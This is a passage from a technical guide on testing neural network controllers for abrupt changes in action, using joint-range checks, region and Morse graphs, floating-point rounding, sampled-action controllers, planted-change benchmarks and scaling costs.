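Groups can also miss an abrupt change completely. Suppose a controller with inputs x and y outputs the direction of the point (x, y) from the origin, as an angle between −π and π. The angle is close to π just above the negative x-axis and close to −π just below it. This jump of 2π occurs across the angle's branch cut, which ends at the origin. On a grid of 0.05-wide boxes with J = 0.8, the check flags only the edges across the negative x-axis and some edges within 0.2 of the origin. A path can therefore go around the origin from one side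 of the cut to the other without crossing a flagged edge, so the boxes on both sides stay in the same group.

The same thing can happen when an abrupt change gradually gets smaller. If the steering network also received the distance to the obstacle, it might steer sharply at close range and hardly at all from far away. The flagged edges would then stop at the distance where the change falls below J, and boxes beyond that distance would connect the two sides.

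A tester should therefore report the flagged edges and use the groups only to describe them. If the two boxes joined by a flagged edge are still in the same group, there is a path between them that goes around the surface.

### Varying J

Lowering J can only remove edges, so groups can split as J falls but never merge, and the groups for all values of J form a hierarchy. To build it, the tester starts with every box separate and adds edges in order of increasing joint range, skipping any edge whose two boxes are already in the same group. For 80 boxes, the 79 edges added this way determine the groups at every J.

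The steering network has one group of 80 boxes if J is 1 rad or more, and two groups of 40 if J is from 0.5 up to 1. Below 0.5, the edges at −0.05 and 0.05 are also removed, which leaves groups of 39, 1, 1 and 39. Any J from 0.5 up to 1 gives the same division into left and right, so a tester who is unsure whether J should be 0.6 or 0.9 can use either.

Joint ranges depend on the width of the boxes, so a second hierarchy on a finer grid can help separate gradual changes from sharp ones. Where the action is 10p, halving the box width halves the joint range. At the steering network's edge at p = 0, the joint range stays at 1 rad until the boxes are narrower than 1 cm. At a true jump that coincides with a box boundary, the joint range never falls below the height of the jump.

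### A published graph for abrupt transitions

Logemann and Veith's graph of linear regions is the published method closest to this procedure. It also treats regions that meet only at a corner as neighbours. They argue that one control step moves the input by less than some small distance ε, so the system passes from each region into a neighbouring one. If the affine maps of the two regions differ greatly, the control behaviour can change suddenly. Their ε corresponds to a δ based on how far the state travels in one step.

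In this kind of graph, a steep ramp is a single node, and its edges mark only the kinks where the slope changes. The steering network's ramp is the middle of three nodes, and the action varies by 1 rad within it, so testing each cell on its own flags the ramp, not comparing it with its neighbours. Logemann and Veith score each edge by the angle between the affine maps of the two cells it joins, which doesn't measure how much the action changes.

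They also draw the controller's path on the graph, with a thicker line where the path crosses between two regions more often. Their mountain-car path starts in region 40, goes through region 2 on a low plane and region 26 on a steep one, and ends in region 19, a large region where the car collects its reward. Combining this path with the range test would show which flagged regions the controller uses. However, a path can skip a narrow region. For example, a car that drifts 5 cm per step can cross the 2 cm steering ramp without any input falling on it.

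Polytopes are hard to picture when there are many inputs, so Logemann and Veith describe each one by the largest box that fits inside it. In a two-dimensional illustration, this box covers 59.4 per cent of the polytope. The boxes leave gaps between them, so they are suitable for an overview but not for a check.

### A directed graph of where the system goes next

The region graph connects cells that touch. A directed graph can instead connect each cell to the cells that the closed-loop system can reach from it after a fixed time. Vieira, Granados and colleagues (2022), in *Morse Graphs*, use such a graph to find where a robot ends up from each starting state:

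1. Divide the state space into a grid of boxes and simulate the system for a time τ from every corner.
2. Draw a ball around each point where a simulation ends, with radius Ld/2, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the motion over time τ and d is the length of a box's diagonal. Add an arrow from the box to every box that these balls touch.
3. Find the recurrent sets. A recurrent set is a largest possible set of boxes in which every box can reach every other by following arrows, and it must contain at least one arrow.
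4. For each remaining box, list the recurrent sets it can reach.

Every state in a box is within d/2 of some corner, so after time τ it is within Ld/2 of where that corner's simulation ended. The arrows therefore include every possible transition, which makes the graph an outer approximation of the motion. The Morse graph keeps only the recurrent sets and shows which ones lead to which. If all paths from a box lead to a single recurrent set that no path leaves, every state in the box reaches that set. These boxes form the set's region of attraction.

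For the steering network, suppose that each control step moves the car sideways by 0.2u(p) metres and that the car stops at the edges of the road. With exact transitions, the grid of 80 boxes has three recurrent sets: the last box on the left, the last box on the right, and the two boxes that meet at p = 0. A car that starts in any of 39 boxes always ends at the right edge, and one that starts in any of another 39 always ends at the left edge. From the two middle boxes, it may go either way. At exactly p = 0, the car steers straight ahead, so it stays at p = 0 and heads for the obstacle.

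In this example, the two uncertain boxes are also the two that the flagged edge connects. This won't always happen, because one kind of graph shows where the system can end up and the other shows where the action changes abruptly. A system with a smooth controller can still end up in different places from nearby states, and an abrupt change in action may not affect the outcome. If a recurrent set contains a flagged edge, the system may cross that edge repeatedly, but it doesn't have to, since the only state that stays in the middle set here is p = 0.

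Steep ramps make the Lipschitz version much less precise. The steering ramp gives the car's motion a Lipschitz constant of 1 + 0.2 × 50 = 11, so with 5 cm boxes the balls have a radius of 27.5 cm. The car moves only 10 cm per step, so the balls reach backwards past the box where it started. All 80 boxes then merge into one recurrent set, which gives no information. With a single constant for the whole road, the boxes must be narrower than about 1.5 cm for the right-hand side to separate again. A local constant would avoid this, because the constant is 1 away from the ramp.

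### How well Morse graphs work on controllers

Vieira and colleagues compared their method with one that trains a neural network to estimate the region of attraction. The percentages below are the shares of the "true" region that each method identified. The "true" region comes from long simulations on a fine grid. LQR, the linear-quadratic regulator, is a classical controller. The acrobot is a two-link pendulum with a motor only at the joint between the links.

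| System and controller | Morse graph | Neural estimate | Simulation steps, Morse graph | Simulation steps, neural estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, learned | 98.5% | 30.18% | 6.6 million | 341.9 million |
| Car, learned | 100% | 91.47% | 520 million | 704.6 million |
| Acrobot, learned then LQR | 98.75% | 13.79% | 2.1 billion | 533 million |
| Car, LQR | 0% | 7.55% | 520 million | 9.9 million |

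The Morse graph did well on all the learned controllers. It failed on the car with LQR because the grid was too coarse, and one recurrent set covered 74 per cent of the state space. The failure was still safe because the Morse graph, unlike the competing methods, did not wrongly include states outside the region of attraction.

For the car with the learned controller, a coarse grid gave a ring-shaped recurrent set. The car makes a loop when it approaches the goal at the wrong angle, and the coarse grid could not distinguish this long manoeuvre from endless circling. A finer grid gave a smaller set.

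The method assumes that the controller is Lipschitz continuous, which excludes any controller with a true jump. *Data-Efficient Characterization of the Global Dynamics of Robot Controllers with Confidence Guarantees* (Vieira, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) makes the same assumption in a version that replaces most of the simulations with a Gaussian process fitted to short trajectories. This version draws arrows from each box to the boxes around its predicted destinations, with a margin that reflects the model's uncertainty at the centre of the box. The stated confidence level therefore holds at the centres but not necessarily throughout the boxes.

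Rivas, Kalies and colleagues (2025), in *Topological Dynamics via Learned Hybrid Systems*, show that this version can find false recurrent sets when the motion changes discontinuously. Their test system is a model of two genes that repress each other, with production rates that jump at fixed thresholds. On a grid of 128 × 128 boxes, the reference calculation gives nine recurrent sets, but the Gaussian process gives 19 because it assumes smoothness and its uncertainty grows near the jumps. Rivas and colleagues instead fit a separate linear model to each mode of the system and learn where the system switches between modes. This recovers all nine sets from the same 50 trajectories, plus measurements of the rate of change along them.

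Their second example is an oscillator with continuous motion, for which the reference has four recurrent sets. Their method found all four. The Gaussian process found two, and using a global Lipschitz constant merged everything into one, much as in the steering example. Neither system has a neural controller, but a controller that switches between modes would introduce similar jumps into the closed loop.

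An outer approximation guarantees that the recurrent sets contain all the recurrent behaviour, but some of the sets may contain none. *An Equivariant Approach to Topological Dynamics* (2026) therefore counts only sets containing states that stay in them forever. The Conley index, a topological quantity, can sometimes prove that a recurrent set contains such states. *Characterizing High-dimensional Dynamics by Combinatorial-Topological Methods on a Latent Space* (2026) leaves out sets whose index is trivial and simplifies the graph by recomputing it on a coarser grid. Like *MORALS* (2023), it works in a learned lower-dimensional space when the full state space has too many dimensions.

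The most common false recurrent set is a single cell with an arrow to itself. In *A Transition System Abstraction Framework for Neural Network Dynamical System Models*, Yang, Mo and colleagues (2024) explain that such an arrow may appear because the cell contains states that stay there forever, or because the time step is too short for the state to leave. They remove the arrow if no recorded trajectory stays in the cell for more than a chosen number of steps. This makes the graph easier to interpret but weakens the guarantee, because an unrecorded trajectory might stay longer. Julian and Kochenderfer split these cells instead, which takes more computation but keeps the result sound.

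Yang and colleagues also choose their cells differently. They halve a cell only if the cut divides the recorded states evenly enough, as measured by entropy. A cut that puts half the states on each side scores 1, and one that puts 90 per cent on one side scores 0.47. This rule does not depend on how much the action changes, so a tester who wants to use the same cells for both graphs should also split cells with a wide range of actions.

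## Checking whether a reported change, or a clean result, can be trusted

The table lists the common causes of false alarms and missed changes, the sign that reveals each one and the test that settles it.

| Error | Cause | Sign | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | Loose enclosure | The range shrinks when the tester halves the box | Run the controller on two inputs at most δ apart |
| False alarm | Border of a fitted model | The change moves when the cells move | Query the original controller on both sides |
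| False alarm | Impossible or unreached input | No recorded state is nearby | Check the physical constraints, then simulate the closed loop |
| False alarm | Randomly drawn actions | Repeating one input changes the action | Compare with repeated draws at one input |
| Missed change | Narrow band between samples | None | Use enclosures or a Lipschitz bound |
| Missed change | Bug in the checking software | Two tools disagree | Run the software on controllers with planted changes |
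| Either | Deployed program differs from the checked network | The two give different actions for one input | Bound the difference, or check the whole program |

### Confirming a change with two inputs

Anyone who reports an abrupt change should supply two inputs that other people can run. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which, when two tools disagree, the burden of proof is on the one that reports a violation. The organisers ignore the output the tool lists for its counterexample and run the network on the input themselves, using a fixed version of the software.

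Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that lay slightly outside the permitted inputs. One tool could prove a property while another "violated" it just outside the permitted set, and both answers would count as correct. The 2026 rules therefore allow no tolerance on inputs. If the output breaks the property only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers don't use the result to penalise a tool that proved the property.

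The simplest way to avoid borderline cases in a δ and J check is to choose a pair with some margin. The positions −0.02 and 0.03 m are exactly δ apart, so rounding could put them over the limit. The positions −0.015 and 0.015 m show the same 1 rad change and are 2 cm inside the limit. If no pair is found, the flag stays unresolved, because a failed search doesn't prove that it was false. If the weights are available, the exact test over pairs of linear regions can resolve it.

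Both inputs must also be physically possible. Controllers for a pendulum often receive the cosine and sine of its angle as separate inputs. A box can contain the pair (0.9, 0.9), but no angle has that cosine and sine, since their squares must add up to 1. The network's action may change abruptly there, but no pendulum can trigger that change. Other inputs are physically possible but never occur in operation. If simulations never reach a state, that suggests the controller won't encounter it in operation, but doesn't prove it.

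### What samples can miss

Suppose a controller steers 0.5 rad to the left everywhere on the four-metre road except in a band 0.02 m wide, where it steers 0.5 rad to the right. Bisection must start from two samples with different steering angles, so it can't find the band unless a sample lands in it.

A random position falls in the band with probability 0.02/4 = 0.005. The chance that n independent samples all miss it is 0.995ⁿ, so the tester needs about 598 uniformly random samples for a 95 per cent chance of at least one hit, and 919 for a 99 per cent chance. After a hit, a query 0.03 m to one side confirms the change. A regular grid needs only 200 positions, because positions spaced 0.02 m apart cannot all miss the band.

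A clean result from 598 samples means that they would probably have hit a band at least 0.02 m wide, if there was one. It does not mean that the controller has a 95 per cent probability of being free of abrupt changes. The same samples would miss a band 2 mm wide about 74 per cent of the time. With more inputs, a band of a given width can take up a far smaller share of the space.

Testers can use samples to rule out abrupt changes between them only if they also know how fast the action can change. Let K be the controller's Lipschitz constant, which bounds that rate, and let h be the spacing of the samples. Every input is within h/2 of a sample, so its action differs from that sample's by at most Kh/2. For two inputs, these differences add up to at most Kh. The controller therefore passes if no two samples within δ + h of each other have actions more than J − Kh apart, because then no two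 inputs within δ of each other can have actions more than J apart.

For a controller with K = 50 radians per metre, samples 4 mm apart reduce the limit from 0.8 to 0.6 rad and require 1,001 queries. If the tester knows only that K is at most 100, the same limit requires 2,001 queries. K has to come from the weights or some other guarantee. Estimating it from the samples is circular, because samples on either side of the band show a slope of zero. Sound enclosures don't have this problem, because the range for any box that contains the band must include both actions.

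### Rounding in the deployed network

Most proofs describe a network that computes with real numbers. A deployed controller usually works in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds the result of each operation. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which is 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. The result also depends on the order of operations, which parallel hardware may change from one run to the next. The paper proves that a verifier can correctly bound the real-valued output and still fail to bound what the deployed program computes. In a network built for the purpose, the two outputs can differ by an arbitrarily large amount.

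The steering network shows the effect on a small scale. Suppose it runs in half precision, where numbers between 64 and 128 are 0.0625 apart. At p = 1301/1024, about 1.27 m, 50p rounds to 63.53125. Adding 0.5 gives 64.03125, which rounds to 64, while subtracting 0.5 gives exactly 63.03125. The action is therefore −0.5 + 64 − 63.03125 = 0.46875 rad instead of 0.5. At the next representable position, a millimetre away, the action is exactly 0.5, so the deployed action changes by 0.03 rad on a stretch of road where the gain should be zero. In single precision, the same effect is only about four millionths of a radian.

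Jia and Rinard were the first to use such gaps systematically to refute verified results, in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020). They tested image classifiers with MIPVerify, a verifier that is complete in theory. They darkened each image until MIPVerify could only just prove that no small perturbation would change its class. Then they found a perturbed image very close to violating the property and made tiny random changes to it to try to make the running network misclassify it. They tried 32 images from each of two datasets on five implementations of the same network, and refuted the proof in 82 of the 320 cases. The implementation with the largest rounding errors, which uses the fast Winograd convolution algorithm, accounted for 32 of them.

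Jia and Rinard warn that adding a small safety margin guarantees nothing, because the rounding error could be larger than the margin allows for. For example, someone who proves a property for perturbations up to 0.1 and claims it only up to 0.09999 could still be wrong.

For ordinary networks, the practical risk looks small. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, searched for false certificates from a certifier that compares the gap between a classifier's two highest scores with a Lipschitz constant times the perturbation size. In single precision, the search found them only for perturbations between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. It found none on three normally trained models at the perturbation sizes people usually test.

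Murray then added a million to the constant of every neuron in the last hidden layer of one model, and adjusted the output layer to cancel it. Accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. But 24 of those now had a nearby image that the running network classified differently. Rounding errors grow with the intermediate values, and they remain after the large values cancel. The steering network has the same problem to a lesser degree, since it subtracts two numbers near 100 to get 0.5.

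A larger Lipschitz constant cannot fix this. Murray points out that a network running in floating point is not a Lipschitz function, because rounding can make two outputs differ by the same amount no matter how close the inputs are. Murray instead keeps the constant for the real-valued network and separately bounds how far rounding can move the output.

To account for rounding, a δ and J check must show that the largest real-valued change plus 2E is at most J, where E is the most that rounding can move the action. For δ = 0.015 m, the steering network's largest change is 0.75 rad, which passes at J = 0.8 without rounding. In half precision, E is about 0.031, so the total is about 0.81 and the proof no longer holds. A separate E for each cell would make the proof hold here, because rounding errors are much smaller near the ramp than at 1.27 m.

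Rounding can also invalidate shortcuts. ReluVal evaluates only the two ends of an interval if the output never decreases across it. But *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) shows that SoftSign, an activation function that never decreases in exact arithmetic, decreases in places in 32-bit arithmetic.

Many controllers run on small processors as 8-bit integer networks. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) treats the real-valued, floating-point and integer versions of a network as different functions that must each be verified separately. But with integer arithmetic, the verifier and the deployed network can agree exactly. Jia and Rinard note that rounding to the nearest representable value removes rounding error completely if the steps between those values are much larger than any possible error.

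### Preprocessing, memory and filters

The network is usually only one part of the program that turns a sensor reading into a command. The other parts can remove an abrupt change found in the network, or add one where the network has none, so a result about the network alone may not hold for the whole program.

Limits on the action can reduce an abrupt change enough to pass the test. If the car's steering stops at 0.3 rad each way, the command changes by at most 0.6 rad across the ramp, so the controller passes at J = 0.8 although its network fails. Rescaling the action can have the opposite effect. If the program doubles the network's output before sending it to the steering, a harmless change of 0.5 rad becomes an abrupt one of 1 rad. Preprocessing can add a true discontinuity, for example by replacing any reading beyond a threshold with a default value, and testing the network alone would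 never find it.

A controller with memory has more inputs to check. If it receives the car's current and previous positions, a box may combine −2 m now with 2 m a tenth of a second ago, a movement no car can make. Limiting the two positions to a plausible distance apart removes false alarms caused by such combinations. A recurrent network carries an internal state from step to step, so it can give two different actions for the same observation. The tester has to include this state among the inputs, because a clean result for one fixed state doesn't rule out abrupt changes at other states.

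Some controllers also plan several actions at once. In *When Do Discrete Actions Make Good Continuous Controllers?*, Yi, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) trained robot-arm controllers that read the last two observations, predict ten actions and carry out eight of them before observing again. During those eight steps, the commands don't respond to the state. At the next prediction, the command can jump because the new sequence doesn't continue the old one. A tester should therefore compare whole sequences at nearby inputs and check the joins between consecutive sequences.

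A filter on the action spreads a change over time. Suppose each new command is 80 per cent of the previous command plus 20 per cent of the network's output. When the steering network switches from −0.5 to 0.5 rad, the command changes by only 0.2 rad in the first step and by a total of 0.83 rad after eight steps. At ten steps per second, a check that compares single commands would pass this controller, but one that allows a change of J = 0.8 rad over a full second would fail it. The filter also makes the previous command an input, so the tester has to hold it fixed when comparing two positions or give it its own tolerance.

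The safest course is to run the final pair of inputs through the complete program, from sensor reading to command, and to state which parts of the program a clean result covers.

### Controllers that sample their actions

Some controllers draw each action from a probability distribution, so two runs at the same input can differ. Suppose the average steering angle changes gently with position, but each action includes random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 rad. Two draws at the same position then differ by more than 0.8 rad about 6 per cent of the time. A tester who compared single actions at pairs of nearby positions, and counted any difference above 0.8 rad as abrupt, would report a change in about that share of pairs, although the distribution hardly changes. The difference between actions at two inputs therefore has to exceed the difference between two draws at one input.

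Yi and colleagues measured this floor for four kinds of controller on simulated kitchen tasks. "Flow" controllers build a sequence of actions from random noise in several steps, while "regression" controllers produce it in one pass. Both come in a continuous version and a discrete one, which chooses each component of the action from 512 levels. Starting from a saved simulation state, they ran one control step with either the normal action or a slightly disturbed one, then gave the resulting observation to the controller.

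They drew two sets of 32 action sequences from the undisturbed observation and a third set from the disturbed one. To compare two sets, they paired their members to minimise the root-mean-square distance between partners. The distance between the two undisturbed sets is the floor, the difference that arises from sampling alone. The next table gives the average distances for the smallest disturbance, in normalised action units.

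| Controller | Floor | Distance after disturbance | Excess over floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete flow | 1.245 | 1.478 | 0.233 |
| Continuous flow | 0.591 | 0.627 | 0.036 |
| Discrete regression | 0.141 | 0.442 | 0.301 |
| Continuous regression | 0 | 0.147 | 0.147 |

Discrete regression reacts most strongly to the disturbance once the floor, the distance measured without any disturbance, is subtracted. Discrete flow has the largest raw distance, but 84 per cent of it is present without the disturbance. Finite samples differ even when they come from the same distribution, and the floor depends on how many draws they contain, so all three sets should be the same size.

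The excess over the floor is less suitable for measuring the size of a change. If the whole distribution shifts by 1 rad and the floor is 0.3 rad, the distance is roughly √(1² + 0.3²) = 1.04 rad. The excess is then 0.74 rad, which would pass at J = 0.8 rad even though the shift is larger than J. A tester can use the floor to decide whether a change is real, and the difference between the average actions to decide whether it exceeds J. Fixing the random seed is another option because it makes the controller deterministic, but a clean result then holds only for that seed.

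Yi and colleagues first added noise only to the robot's readings of its own position and found no measurable response, so they disturbed the simulator instead, which also changes the camera images. For a controller with cameras, a clean result from varying one group of inputs may only mean that the controller relies on the others.

### Testing the check on planted changes

A tester can measure how reliable a check is by running it on controllers with known changes. In a ReLU network with one input, adding

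a·[ReLU(k(p − c) + 0.5) − ReLU(k(p − c) − 0.5)]

to the output plants a ramp of height a and width 1/k, centred at c. Subtracting a second ramp a little further along turns it into a band where the action departs and returns. Some ramps should be slightly too small to count, such as 0.7 rad for J = 0.8, because a check that flags everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The tester then records the share of planted changes that the check finds, the number of flags elsewhere, and the distance between each reported location and the true one. A flag elsewhere may be a real change in the original controller, so it counts as a false alarm only after a closer look.

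Verification tools need this kind of test too. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every instance in one set of image networks, and no other tool could find a counterexample. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver. In response, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench*, for which they trained 26 networks with 206 planted counterexamples. One part of the training objective made each network wrong at the chosen inputs, but only by a small margin. The other part made it robust everywhere else, so that the quick searches many verifiers run first would not find the planted points. They discarded any counterexample that a stronger search could find, and added ordinary instances so that developers couldn't assume every property was false.

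The test exposed bugs in the established verifiers Marabou, NeuralSAT and alpha-beta-CROWN, the last of which later won the 2026 competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) included a set of these instances in which every property is false, so a verifier that reports a proof probably has a bug. A tester can run such a test before trusting a clean result, though passing it doesn't prove that the tool is sound.

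Learned models can also contain jumps that nobody planted. In *Learning Piecewise-Smooth Dynamical Systems*, Murari, Budd and colleagues (2026) studied an oscillator with position q and velocity p. Its damping changes sign at q = −1 and q = 1, and its acceleration jumps only on these two lines. They trained two networks of similar size on 10,000 noisy samples of the motion, and gave both networks the side of each line that a sample was on. One network used stepped ReLUs throughout. The other used them only to process the side information, so it could jump only on the two lines.

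One test for jumps in a trained network compares its outputs at distance h on opposite sides of a point, in four directions, and takes the largest difference. It then repeats this at distance 2h. On a continuous slope, doubling the distance roughly doubles the difference, while at a jump the difference hardly changes. The test therefore counts a point as a jump if the difference at 2h is less than 1.35 times the difference at h and the difference is not negligible. It then measures what fraction of the total jump size lies more than 2h from the known lines. The test found no jumps away from the lines in the constrained network, but it did find some in the unconstrained network, even though that network had received the correct partition.

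The result of this ratio test depends on h. At the centre of the steering ramp, h = 2.5 mm gives differences of 0.25 and 0.5 rad, a ratio of 2, so the test correctly classifies the ramp as continuous. With h = 10 mm, both differences are 1 rad, so the test wrongly classifies the ramp as a jump. The classification changes at about h = 7.4 mm.

Murari and colleagues also measured location error, as the angle and offset between the recovered switching plane and the true one. They looked for points where trajectories from a climate model suddenly changed velocity, and fitted a plane to these candidates. Sharp but smooth turns and measurement noise produced some false candidates. With mild noise, an ordinary least-squares fit to all the candidates was off by 41.7 degrees. A method that repeatedly fits planes to a few random candidates, and keeps the plane with the most candidates close to it,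 was off by 0.10 degrees. With five times as much noise, both methods were off by more than 44 degrees.

They derive a condition for a jump to stand out from smooth motion on average:

κ|R| > 2β + α + σ‖c‖√d

Here κ is the size of the jump, R measures how much of it the velocity estimate captures, and α and β bound the errors due to curvature. The last term accounts for noise with standard deviation σ, where c contains the weights of the estimate and d is the number of state variables. Planting jumps of several sizes shows where this limit lies for a particular check.

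A large jump can be invisible in recorded trajectories. In one example, x increases when y is positive and decreases when y is negative, while y never changes. The velocity jumps at y = 0, but no trajectory crosses that line, so none shows a sudden change of velocity. A tester who can query the controller directly would find the jump by comparing one input from each side of the line.

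## How the cost grows with the number of inputs, and ways to reduce it

With one input, 80 boxes cover the whole range of the steering network. Each additional input multiplies the number of boxes by 80 if its range is also 80 tolerances long. The last column of the table assumes a verifier that bounds a million boxes per second.

| Inputs | Boxes | Neighbours per box | Boxes on a surface that crosses the domain | Time for all boxes |
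|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6,400 | 8 | 80 | 6 milliseconds |
| 3 | 512,000 | 26 | 6,400 | 0.5 seconds |
| 5 | 3.3 billion | 242 | 41 million | 55 minutes |
| 6 | 260 billion | 728 | 3.3 billion | 3 days |
| 12 | 7 × 10²² | 531,440 | 9 × 10²⁰ | 2 billion years |

With 12 inputs, doubling the width of every box divides the number of boxes by 4,096, but the check would still take half a million years and would raise more false alarms. Some checks also need boxes much narrower than δ, and the mountain car problem required 341,523 cells with only two inputs.

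With five inputs, comparing neighbouring boxes pair by pair takes 121 comparisons per box, but five passes through a full grid give the same result. Two boxes on the grid touch exactly when both belong to some block that is two boxes wide in every direction. All the boxes in a block touch each other, so the widest joint range of any pair in it is the block's highest maximum action minus its lowest minimum. A program can find these two numbers for every block by going through the grid once per input, each time combining neighbours along one axis.

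### Surfaces and pockets

Adaptive splitting keeps boxes large where the action hardly changes, but it still needs small boxes where the controller switches between two actions. These places usually form a surface with one dimension fewer than the input space, such as a curve in a plane. Suppose the car steers right when p is below a threshold and left when p is above it, and the threshold depends on four other inputs. For each combination of intervals of those four inputs, a column of 80 boxes runs along the p axis. Every column crosses the surface, so it contains at least one box with both actions, unless the surface runs exactly along box edges. With 80⁴ columns, at least 41 million or so boxes lie on the surface. Adaptive splitting therefore reduces the number of boxes by at most a factor of 80 here, the same as removing one input.

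In *Hyperspherical Sparse Approximation Techniques for High-Dimensional Discontinuity Detection*, Zhang, Webster and colleagues (2016) approximated a function that is 1 inside a ball and 0 outside it, using a grid that adds points wherever its interpolation is poor. To estimate the function's integral with an error below 0.01, the grid needed 969 points with two inputs and 936,093 with three. With four inputs, plain random sampling did better than the grid.

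Finding a single point on such a surface is easy, however. Random samples soon land on both sides, and bisection between two samples on opposite sides takes about ten queries, whatever the number of inputs. A tester who only wants to know whether the controller has an abrupt change can stop at the first confirmed pair. A tester who needs to map the whole surface, for example to separate intended switches from faults, needs the 41 million boxes.

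A small region where the action differs is much harder to find by sampling. Suppose the region is a cube 0.02 wide, and each of the three inputs has a range of 4. A random sample has a probability of 0.005³, or one in eight million, of landing in the cube, so a 95 per cent chance of at least one hit requires about 24 million samples. With five inputs, it requires nearly a trillion.

Enclosures can require far less computation in this case. If they are tight and the action is constant outside the pocket, only the box that contains the pocket needs further cuts. If no cut goes through the pocket, six cuts on each of three axes leave 19 boxes, and the one containing the pocket is 0.0625 wide. The savings are smaller when the enclosures are loose.

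### How many linear regions there can be

The number of linear regions depends on the network as well as on its inputs. In a network with one hidden layer, each of the N neurons switches at a hyperplane. Ferlez and Shoukry (2020), in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, use the standard result that N hyperplanes divide a space with n dimensions into at most

C(N,0) + C(N,1) + … + C(N,n)

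regions, where C(N,k) is the number of ways to choose k of the N hyperplanes. For fixed n, this grows like Nⁿ/n!. With 64 neurons, the limit is 2,081 regions for two inputs, 8.3 million for five and 4.2 trillion for 12. Doubling the neurons to 128 multiplies the limit by about 4 for two inputs and 33 for five. The growth is therefore polynomial in the number of neurons but exponential in the number of inputs.

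Listing the regions requires solving roughly nN linear programs per region. Ferlez and Shoukry use such a list to prove that a network's outputs stay within given limits. The exact δ and J test compares pairs of regions, so in the worst case the number of programs grows with the square of the number of regions.

Ferlez and Shoukry prove a similar result for two-level lattice networks, which take the maximum of several minimums of affine functions. They tested their method on networks with two inputs and up to 64 affine functions, where the time to list the regions grew almost in proportion to the number of regions. Converting a deep network to this form doesn't remove the difficulty, because the lattice network can be exponentially larger than the original. A method that stays fast as both inputs and neurons increase is unlikely to exist, because networks can encode 3-SAT, a logic problem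 with no known efficient algorithm, using one input per variable.

Adding layers raises the maximum number of linear regions. For a network with n inputs and L hidden layers of N neurons each, *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) quotes an upper bound that grows like N^(Ln), which is polynomial in the width of the layers but exponential in the depth and the number of inputs. *Topological Expressivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) uses a more detailed bound that is also polynomial in the width. The maximum can in fact grow exponentially with depth, since with two inputs and layers of 64 neurons, each extra layer multiplies a known lower bound on the maximum by 32.

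*Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* proves that the maximum number of linear regions grows exponentially with the total number of neurons if there are at least a third as many inputs as neurons in a layer. For example, the maximum for a network with ten inputs and two layers of 30 neurons is at least 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion.

These figures describe the worst possible weights. A particular controller may have far fewer regions, but there is no dependable shortcut for finding out. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, prove that exact counting is intractable even with one hidden layer, unless a widely believed conjecture fails. With two or more hidden layers, it is hard even to decide whether the network has more than one region, and estimating the number roughly is also intractable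 in general. A tester may therefore not know whether listing the regions will take a minute or a year, and should set a time limit.

The number of regions also depends on how a region is defined. Stargalla and colleagues give an example of a network with two inputs and six neurons that has seven activation patterns. Only five cover any area, and those five use only three different affine maps. An algorithm that moves from pattern to pattern can therefore do more work than is needed to analyse the controller's behaviour.

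### Checking only the states that matter

A tester can skip states where the choice of action has no serious consequences. Genin, Papusha and colleagues did this in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight* for a small network that steers an aircraft up or down to avoid an intruder. Its inputs are the relative altitude, the relative vertical speed and the time until the two aircraft are in horizontal conflict. They call a state critical if the aircraft can still escape, but only by choosing a suitable action now.

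Of the 23.2 million cubes in the partition, about 185,000 contained critical states. A logical solver proved 21,400 of these safe, and over 90 per cent of the rest had an actual counterexample. In a random sample of encounters, only 9.9 per cent visited a critical cube.

The restriction reduced the work by a factor of 125, compared with a factor of 80 for removing one input from a grid with 80 boxes per axis. It requires a model of the aircraft's motion, because the tester has to calculate which states are critical before checking the network. The check would miss abrupt changes outside the critical set, which cannot directly cause a collision but can still wear out an actuator or alarm passengers.

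Another option is to keep only the boxes that recorded trajectories visit. A thousand trajectories of 300 steps visit at most 300,000 boxes, however many inputs the controller has. The result does not cover states missing from the recordings, including those the system reaches only after a rare disturbance. Replacing the recordings with a sound calculation of all reachable states avoids this problem, but that calculation also becomes harder as the number of inputs grows.

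### Lines and slices

*Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) shows that for randomly initialised networks, the average number of linear regions along a line is proportional to the number of neurons times the length of the line, so it doesn't grow exponentially with the number of inputs. The same holds for any fixed curve in a high-dimensional input space. If the gradients and constants stay well behaved during training, it should roughly hold for trained networks too. Exact checks along trajectories, with an algorithm such as ExactLine, therefore remain practical for controllers with many inputs.

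A two-dimensional slice varies two inputs and fixes the others at their values in a chosen state. Each slice takes 6,400 boxes, regardless of the number of inputs. A controller with 12 inputs has 66 such slices through each state, so covering them all takes 422,400 boxes per state.

Slices miss changes that occur only when several inputs move together. Suppose a controller has three inputs, and its action is the average of u(p), u(q) and u(r), where u is the steering network. On any slice that varies two of them, the action changes by at most two-thirds of a radian, so every slice passes at J = 0.8. But moving all three inputs from −0.01 to 0.01 changes the action by one radian. The tester can find some of these changes by also following diagonal lines, for example in the direction in which the action changes fastest or the system is moving.

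### Learned latent spaces

A robot with dozens of joints often moves in only a few distinct patterns, so a neural network may be able to compress its state to two or three numbers. *MORALS* builds a Morse graph in such a compressed, or latent, space. Its method has four steps:

1. Record trajectories of the robot under its controller.
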